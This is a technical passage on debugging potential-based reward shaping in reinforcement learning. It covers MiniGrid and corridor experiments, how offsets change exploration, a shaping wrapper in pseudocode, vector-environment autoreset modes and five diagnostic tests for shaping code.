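In SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned. Almost all their training episodes ran to the 324-step limit. The other seven reached success rates of 0.94 to 1.00. Every agent learned when the view was 7×7 with the same potential, or 5×5 without shaping.

The small reward for standing still was an obvious possible cause of the failures. Discounting makes it harmless over a whole episode, but the undiscounted sum of rewards grows with every step. In the failed runs, this sum was between 2.51 and 2.77 for episodes that timed out and between 2.11 and 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal.

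Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every nonterminal state. An agent that stood still then lost up to 0.01 per step, and in the runs that learned, episodes that timed out earned less shaping reward than successful ones. But two of the ten new agents still never learned. The agents' greedy policies, which always take the most probable action, looped in 47 per cent of test episodes, compared with 41 per cent before the shift. The reward for standing still therefore cannot explain the loops on its own, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the cause open.

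The shift also introduced a penalty for reaching the goal. The shortest path in this grid is 12 steps, so the last cell before the goal now has a potential of 1 − 1/12, and entering the goal loses 0.92 in shaping. The task reward for reaching the goal is 1 minus 0.0028 for each step taken, so the total is positive only if the agent arrives in fewer than 30 steps. An untrained agent rarely does, so its first successes may end with a negative reward. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents with the shifted potential were still succeeding in less than 5 per cent of training episodes, compared with three with the unshifted potential.

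Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other causes but did not test either. The critic has to learn V − Φ, and Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, which the agent may not be able to tell from a small view. Reward normalisation may also have scaled the shaping reward badly. Unshaped agents loop too. In LavaCrossing with the 7×7 view, their greedy policies timed out in 38 per cent of episodes, and every timeout was a loop. An agent without memory makes the same greedy choice whenever it has the same view, so it cannot escape once it returns to an earlier position facing the same way.

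The evidence on loops is thin. One condition failed in three of ten runs and the other in none, which could easily be chance, and the registered comparison between the two was not significant (p = 0.22). Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose the shifted potential after seeing the first results. They used a single PPO configuration and two small tasks, and did not test whether giving the critic the distance directly would help.

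### How the offset changes exploration

Adding a constant to the potential in all nonterminal states leaves the optimal policy unchanged but affects which actions a new learner repeats. Müller and Kudenko show that in Q-learning, when all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update raises the value of a nonterminal action only if its total reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. If the value rises, a learner that mostly takes the highest-valued action will repeat that action.

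When action values start at zero, any positive reward can lead an agent to repeat an action. In the corridor with the potential −d, staying earns 0.5, so an agent that happens to stay first has a reason to stay again. A large positive potential can instead discourage progress. With 150 − d, correctly set to zero at the end, the first step forward earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, so taking that step lowers its estimated value.

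Even the ideal potential, the optimal value function, works well only with suitable initial Q-values. In a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko's learner converged quickly with this potential when its Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

Their remedy is to shift the potential so that an ordinary step without shaping would neither raise nor lower a starting value. If b is the amount to add to each nonterminal reward, the potential in nonterminal states changes by b / (γ − 1), and the matching choice is

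b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where r is the task's usual reward per step. They tested this in a gridworld with three sets of starting values and γ = 0.95. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent learned the shortest path within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting values.

When each step instead had a reward of −1, some runs with the matching shift converged quickly and others not at all. With starting values of zero, b is 1 and the shift lowers the potential by 20. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when the 250-step limit expires, so the agent gets a bonus of about 20 wherever it runs out of time. Some agents learned to move in and out of the cell where an earlier episode had stopped. The bonus cancels out over the whole episode, but a learner that observes only its position attributes it to the cell.

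The two other tests used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, and show that a bonus for ending the episode helps when the only true ending is the goal but hurts when it is failure. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright. Agents did well with b at or below zero, but almost always failed with b above zero. At γ = 0.99, a b of 1 would add 1 to the reward for every ordinary step and 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls. In Mountain Car, the agent has to drive an underpowered car up a hill and gets a reward of −1 for each step. Agents solved this task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 worked best.

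*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with a constant added to the reward. A negative constant lowers the value of every action the agent tries, so untried actions look better and the agent explores more. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, this sped up Q-learning considerably and worked better than a bonus for rarely visited states. A positive constant makes the agent keep to familiar actions, and Sun and colleagues recommend using one when learning from a fixed set of recorded data.

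These results seem to conflict with Müller and Kudenko's gridworld, where overly optimistic starting values prevented the agent from learning in time. The results probably differ because Müller and Kudenko's potential already pointed to the goal from every cell, so trying every action wasted time, while the agent in the maze had no such guidance and needed to explore.

### Telling a learning failure from a reward fault

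Comparing the agent's behaviour with a known good one, such as a scripted path to the goal from the same start, can show whether the shaping is responsible for a bad habit. The comparison needs three returns for each behaviour: the discounted task return, the discounted shaped return and the undiscounted shaped return. All three should use rewards from before normalisation, and the discounted returns should use the agent's own γ. If a training limit ends the episode, the discounted returns should also include the value of what would have followed.

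For the shortest-path potential in the MiniGrid tasks, three typical behaviours give approximately these returns:

| Behaviour | Task reward, discounted | Shaped, discounted | Shaped, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 20 steps | 0.78 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
| Die in lava halfway, on step 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Loop at three quarters of the starting distance | 0 | 1.00 | 2.68 |

The difference between the two discounted returns is 1.00 in every row, the negative of the starting potential. The shaping therefore favours none of these behaviours, and an agent that dies or loops has failed to learn the task. The loop has the highest undiscounted sum, even though the code is correct. Training logs usually record undiscounted sums, so looping episodes that score higher than successful ones in a log are not evidence of a bug.

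If the difference between shaped and unshaped return varies between behaviours, the problem is in the reward. With the one-sided bonus, the difference is about 0.9 for walking to the goal and 2.0 for the back-and-forth loop. Adding the task reward brings the walk to only 1.7, so the loop is the better policy under the shaped reward, and longer training would only reinforce it. In the corridor with the discount left out of the shaping, the difference is 8.94 for walking to the goal and 38.89 for waiting beside it.

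The bad behaviour may also earn the highest return under the discounted task reward alone. In that case shaping is not the cause, and the designer has to reconsider the task or the discount factor.

If the returns rule out shaping as the cause, the next step is to examine the learner. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) did this for a PPO agent that plays a broker in a simulated market with a known best strategy. They checked the reward against an exact single-step identity. In a market with random client orders, the agent still averaged a payoff of −7.06, while the best strategy earned 0.13. In a simpler version of the market, the same kind of network imitated the best actions well when trained on them directly, so the network's capacity was probably not the main problem.

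The critic was a more likely cause. Wong and Campajola picked 120 states, compared two nearby actions in each by simulating the rest of the episode many times, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as the simulations. It did so in 51.7 per cent of cases, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

They also tried shaping with the optimal value function, which should remove the need to look ahead. Over five pairs of runs, the average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.00 to 8.14, so the experiment shows no reliable gain. Shaping increased the standard deviation of the rewards by about 75 per cent, and this extra noise may have masked the more direct signal that shaping provides.

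## Writing and testing the shaping code

Comparing the returns of different behaviours can show that a shaping reward is faulty, but rarely which line of code to change. The shaping code is about ten lines long, and five tests with known answers expose most of its faults.

### The wrapper

A *wrapper* is code around an environment that passes on the agent's actions and can change what the environment returns. A shaping wrapper needs the environment, the potential function and the agent's discount factor `gamma`, which should come from the same setting the learner uses.

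```
reset():
    s = env.reset()
    phi_old = potential(s)
    return s

step(action):
    s_next, r, terminated, truncated = env.step(action)
    if terminated:
        phi_new = 0
    else:
        phi_new = potential(s_next)    # also when truncated
    F = gamma * phi_new - phi_old
    phi_old = phi_new
    log(task_reward = r, shaping = F)
    return s_next, r + F, terminated, truncated
```

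The wrapper checks for termination before it evaluates the potential, so a terminal state gets a potential of zero regardless of the formula. It stores each state's potential for the next step instead of evaluating the same state again, which avoids the snapshot error.

This version treats every truncation as a training limit, so the learner has to bootstrap there. If the time limit is part of the task, an inner wrapper should report it as termination and add the remaining time to the observation. The shaping code and the learner then receive the same signal, which prevents the two faulty combinations of potential and bootstrapping.

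The shaping wrapper belongs outside any frame-skipping wrapper, such as the RepeatAction wrapper that Gymnasium added in version 1.3.0, and outside any clipping of the task reward. It belongs inside any wrapper that rescales observations with running statistics, because otherwise a state's potential would change during training.

The separate log of task rewards lets the designer judge the agent on the task alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar go further and remove the shaping when they evaluate an agent.

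### A stored potential that outlives its episode

If `reset` does not refresh the stored potential, the last value from one episode enters the first reward of the next. With Φ_old for the leftover value, the new episode's return contains an extra

Φ(s₀) − Φ_old.

In the corridor with the potential −d, the value left over from a finished episode is 0, so the first step forward in the next episode earns −48.51 instead of 1.49.

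No action in the new episode can change this amount, so it does not affect how complete episodes rank. It can still mislead a learner that bootstraps. With the potential 150 − d, the extra amount after a finished episode is 100. If half of the agent's visits to the starting cell are first steps, every action there receives an average bonus of 50. The estimated value of going forward is then 6.11 − 100 + 50 = −43.89. Staying earns the same average bonus and returns the agent to the starting cell, whose estimated value also includes that bonus. The estimated value of staying is therefore at least −1 + 50 + 0.99 × (−43.89) = 5.55, so the agent prefers to stay at the start.

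Skipping the first shaping reward is an unsafe repair. Some code sets the stored value to "none" at reset and gives no shaping reward until it has a value to subtract. This leaves Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) in the return, and this term depends on the agent's first action. With the potential 50 − d, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 5.12, while staying for one step and then walking gives 6.05.

Plangym, a library for planning in simulators, uses "none" safely. Its version of LunarLander clears the stored potential at reset, then immediately takes one step with the engines off. This hidden step fills in the potential of the same state that the agent first observes. Plangym also saves the stored potential with the rest of the simulator's state. Otherwise, when a planner jumped back to an earlier state, its next reward would subtract the potential of the state it jumped from.

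### Environments that reset themselves

Training programs often run many copies of an environment in parallel as a *vector environment*. The copies finish at different times, so the library usually resets each one automatically. The observation that arrives with the end-of-episode signal may then belong to the next episode.

Libraries differ in when they reset a copy whose episode has ended. Gymnasium used to reset it on the same step. According to its release notes, version 1.0 moved the reset to the next step, and version 1.1 restored the old behaviour as an option. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes the resulting next-step, same-step and disabled modes. *Vectorized Environments* documents same-step resets for Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, and ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* implements them with a different key name.

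| Library and mode | Observation returned at the end | Where to find the true final observation |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, next-step (default) | The true final one | The returned observation |
| Gymnasium, same-step | The first of the next episode | `info["final_obs"]` |
| Gymnasium, disabled | The true final one | The returned observation |
| Stable-Baselines3 | The first of the next episode | `terminal_observation` in that copy's info |
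| ManiSkill, automatic reset on | The first of the next episode | `infos["final_observation"]` |

Before version 1.0, Gymnasium used the name `final_observation`. Old code that looks for this key and uses the returned observation when the key is missing works in next-step mode, but in same-step mode it silently uses the wrong state. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, has a component that restores the true final observation. Gym versions before 0.22 did not return that observation, so TorchRL substitutes "not a number", which makes a potential computed from it fail visibly.

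#### What the wrong observation adds

The damage occurs mainly at training limits. If the shaping code evaluates the next episode's first state s₀' instead of the true final state s_T, the return contains an extra

γ^T (Φ(s₀') − Φ(s_T)).

This penalises progress because an agent that has come far ends in a state with a higher potential than the start. In the corridor with a 30-step limit, an agent that walks forward loses 0.740 × 30 = 22.19. With the potential 50 − d, the next episode's first state has potential 0, so the error is the same as from setting the potential to zero at the limit. If the learner bootstraps from the true final state, the agent again does best by staying at the start.

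If the learner also makes this mistake and bootstraps from s₀', the two uses of Φ(s₀') cancel, and the total becomes G + γ^T V(s₀'). Walking and staying are then both worth 4.52 under the 30-step limit. The shaping no longer distorts anything, but the agent gets no credit for the distance it has covered, and correcting only the shaping code would bring the penalty back.

According to Gymnasium's release notes, learners often skip evaluating the final state because they assume that environments only terminate. Towers notes that in same-step mode, a learner that accepts the resulting error doesn't need the final observation. But at a training limit, the shaping reward needs that observation even if the learner ignores it.

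At a true ending, a wrapper that sets the terminal potential to zero computes the last reward correctly whichever observation it receives. But in same-step mode it must then store the potential of the returned observation, because storing the zero recreates the leftover-value bug.

In next-step mode, the step after an episode ends resets the environment and ignores the agent's action (pseudo-rnd-thoughts, *The Value of Autoresetting*). A shaping wrapper around the whole vector environment still computes a reward for this step. In the corridor with potential −d, that reward is 0.99 × (−50) − 0 = −49.5. The learner must exclude this step from training, and the tests below must exclude it from their sums.

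#### Wrapping each copy first

The simplest solution is to put the shaping wrapper around each environment copy before combining them. The automatic reset then happens outside the wrapper, so the wrapper receives every true final observation and every call to `reset`. Gymnasium supports this through the `wrappers` argument of `make_vec`, and Stable-Baselines3 through the `wrapper_class` argument of `make_vec_env`.

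Shaping at the vector level may be much faster if the potential is a large neural network, because the network can be evaluated for all copies at once. Gymnasium's class for changing rewards at that level passes on only the rewards, so a shaping wrapper has to override `reset` and `step`. The wrapper should also read the reset mode from the environment's metadata and raise an error if it does not support that mode, as Gymnasium's base class for observation wrappers does in same-step mode.

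### Five tests

The tests compare the shaping rewards with values known in advance. They should take the agent's γ from the learner and compute Φ(s₀) with a separate call to the potential function. If a test takes γ from the wrapper instead, it won't catch a wrong shaping discount, because the intermediate potentials in the discounted sum still cancel when the test uses the same wrong γ.

1. In every terminated episode, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is −Φ(s₀).
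2. In every closed loop of L steps through nonterminal states, starting and ending in s, the sum is (γ^L − 1)Φ(s).
3. Adding a constant c to every nonterminal potential changes the sum of every terminated episode by −c.
4. A small version of the task, solved exactly with and without shaping, has the same optimal actions, and V' = V − Φ in every nonterminal state.
5. Scripted policies that finish, wait, quit and loop have the same gaps in return with and without shaping.

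The first test needs episodes of different lengths that reach every kind of ending, with at least two run in a row to reveal any potential left over from the previous episode. In the corridor with the potential −d, the discounted sum of shaping rewards should be 50. The test also applies to truncated episodes, where the sum should be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The loop test is the cleanest check of the discount because it involves no reset and no episode end. It needs a state whose potential is far from zero, because at the starting cell, where the potential is 0, the test passes with any discount. Staying in the corridor's last cell with the potential 50 − d should earn a shaping reward of −0.49, whereas code that omits the discount gives 0.

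Adding a constant to the potential exposes errors that the original formula hides. The potential −d is already zero at the goal, so the discounted sum of shaping rewards is correct for an agent that reaches the goal even if the code has no rule for terminal states. Adding 50 to the potential should lower that sum by 50. Without the rule, the goal's potential also rises to 50, so over a 50-step episode with a discount of 0.99, the sum falls by only 50 × (1 − 0.99^50) = 19.75.

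For the fourth test, the program should build the table of rewards by calling the actual shaping function on every transition. It should then compare values as well as actions, because a faulty shaping function can still produce the right actions on a small task. In a five-cell corridor with the potential −d, leaving out the discount does not change the best policy, but it changes the value at the start from 14.61 to 14.51, which reveals the error.

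The exact values can also test the learner. If the critic holds V − Φ, its temporal-difference errors should equal those of an unshaped learner that holds V. Along the optimal path through the corridor, these errors should all be zero, even at a training limit. With the potential Φ = 50 − d and a cut-off at d = 20, a learner that fails to bootstrap there produces an error of 21.52. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the identity is exact only for unnormalised rewards.

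The fifth test shows whether a fault is large enough to matter. Without shaping, finishing in the corridor beats each of the other three behaviours by 6.11, and the margin should be the same with shaping. Waiting and looping never end on their own, so the tester can remove the time limit and run them for 2,000 steps, after which γ^T is about two billionths. This test should use the rewards that reach the learner, so that it includes any clipping or normalisation.

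#### Testing a reward without knowing its potential

A programmer who inherits a reward function may not know what potential it uses, or whether it uses one. Jenner and colleagues prove a converse of the cancelling-sum result. If, for every starting state, a bounded reward gives the same discounted total along all endless paths from that state, then it is the shaping reward of some bounded potential.

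A test can't check every path, but comparing two short ones may be enough to show that a shaping reward is not potential-based. If two paths have the same start, end and length, their discounted totals of shaping reward must be equal. In the corridor, "forward, then stay" and "stay, then forward" both lead from d = 50 to d = 49 in two steps. Correct shaping with the potential −d gives 1.98 for each. Using the undiscounted decrease in distance as the reward gives 1 for the first path and 0.99 for the second, so that reward is not potential-based at γ = 0.99.

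#### Checking old logs

The undiscounted sums in training logs have a known value too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into progress and a small amount per step, which gives a total of

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T)].

With the straight-line potential, which lies between −1 and 0, the sum of the shaping rewards cannot exceed 4.24 over 324 steps. Episodes that timed out had sums of 2.05 to 2.50, but with the one-sided bonus their sums were 11.0 to 11.5, which is more than any correct shaping reward with that potential could produce.

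### Reading the residual

When the first test fails, the size of the residual often indicates the cause. The residual is the measured sum plus Φ(s₀), which should be zero for a terminated episode.

| Residual | Fault | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| γ^T Φ(s_T) | Nonzero terminal potential | Divided by γ^T, it depends only on the final state |
| γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}) | Last shaping reward missing | Divided by γ^(T−1), it depends only on the state before the end |
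| (γ_s − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) Φ(s_{T−1})] | Wrong discount | Zero after one step, then grows in size while the potential keeps its sign |
| Φ(s₀) − Φ_old | Stored value not refreshed | Depends on how the previous episode ended |
| Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) | First shaping reward missing | Depends on the first move only |
| Sum of γ^t (Φ_{t−1}(s_t) − Φ_t(s_t)) | Fresh evaluation of a changing potential | Disappears when the programmer stops the updates |

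If the shaping code uses the wrong discount, γ_s, dividing the residual by the sum in brackets gives γ_s − γ, and adding γ recovers γ_s. Discounting makes the residual level off as episodes get longer, so at γ = 0.99 its growth is easiest to see in episodes of up to a few hundred steps.

If the rewards logged by the wrapper pass the test but those in the learner's memory fail it, something between the two is changing the rewards, usually clipping or running normalisation.

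### From behaviour to fault

Faults in shaping code usually show up first as odd behaviour in the agent. Several faults can cause the same behaviour, and the sign of the potential determines which way a wrong discount pushes the agent.

| Behaviour | Possible fault | Result that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ends episodes early | Positive terminal potential | Test 1: residual of γ^T Φ(s_T) |
| Ends episodes early | Shaping discount too high with a negative potential, or too low with a positive one | Test 2: error proportional to the potential |
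| Ends episodes early | Constant subtracted from every reward | Test 2 on the learner's rewards: same error in every state |
| Prolongs episodes | Negative terminal potential | Test 1: residual of γ^T Φ(s_T) |
| Prolongs episodes | Shaping discount too high with a positive potential, or too low with a negative one | Test 2: error proportional to the potential |
| Waits for a training limit | No bootstrapping there | Tests 1 to 3 pass; the learner's error at the cut-off is wrong |
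| Avoids progress before a training limit | Potential set to zero there, or taken from the next episode | Tests 1 and 3 on truncated episodes |
| Loops | Bonus for progress with no matching loss | Test 2: fails even with a fixed potential |
| Loops | Fresh evaluation of a changing potential | Test 2: passes once the updates stop |
| Any of these | Learning failure | All tests pass, including the learner's check |

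When the starting potential is zero, the two faults that make an agent avoid progress can leave the same residual in the first test. Adding c to every state's potential distinguishes them. In an episode that a training limit cuts off after T steps, the sum should change by −c(1 − γ^T), as Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive. It still changes by that amount if the code wrongly takes the final potential from the first state of the next episode, because that state's potential also rises by c. If the code sets the final potential to zero, the sum changes by −c.

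### Two faults in one corridor

Suppose the corridor code leaves out the discount and also keeps the last observed potential at the end of an episode. The potential is 50 − d and the agent's γ is 0.99. Walking to the goal is the best policy under this faulty reward, so a trained agent's behavior may show no sign of either error.

The first test fails, but its residual is misleading. The starting potential is 0, so every sum should be 0:

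| Script | Both faults | Discount corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the goal | 39.50 | 30.25 | 0 |
| Walk to the last cell, then quit | 38.89 | 29.65 | 0 |
| Walk to the last cell, wait 100 steps, then quit | 38.89 | 10.85 | 0 |

With both faults present, waiting for 100 steps adds to the mismatch term and shrinks the boundary term by the same amount. The residual therefore does not change, even though the discount is wrong.

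The loop test separates a discount mismatch from faults in handling episode endings because it never reaches an ending. One step of waiting in the last cell should earn a shaping reward of −0.49 but earns 0. Dividing the excess of 0.49 by the cell's potential of 49 gives 0.01, so the code is using a shaping discount of 1 instead of 0.99.

After the programmer corrects the discount, dividing each remaining residual by its episode's γ^T gives 50 for the episode that reached the goal and 49 for both episodes that ended beside it. These values are the last observed potentials, and setting the terminal potential to zero removes the residuals. The programmer should correct the discount first, because setting the terminal potential to zero makes a missing discount more harmful.

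The original code also fails the other three tests. Adding 50 to the potential formula leaves every sum unchanged instead of lowering it by 50. In a five-cell corridor with the potential 5 − d, the optimal actions are right, but the value at the start is 14.51 instead of 9.61. The shaped return for finishing is 45.61 higher than for quitting, but it should be only 6.11 higher.

### What the tests miss

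A test run only at the start of training cannot detect errors caused by later changes in the potential. Forbes and colleagues note that many exploration rewards are trainable functions. For these, the first test should run throughout training. It needs only one extra sum per episode, and a residual that appears after a week of training will show up in the log.

Even continuous testing can miss drift in a learned potential. If the program updates the potential only between episodes, each episode uses one fixed function, so its shaping rewards cancel exactly and the test passes. The critic still has to relearn V − Φ after each update, and it may never catch up. A programmer can watch for drift by recording the potential of a few hundred fixed states at regular intervals and comparing the changes with the size of the task reward.

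A potential that depends on the agent's path, such as the one for the useless pass in the corridor, can also satisfy the first test while misleading the learner. The fourth test reveals this only if the small version includes the pass, because the solver then computes two values for what the learner treats as one cell.

The tests can also miss rare endings, such as a simulator crash that the environment reports as termination, because a scripted episode may never produce one. Random actions reach some of these cases, and the running log of residuals catches others when they first occur in training.
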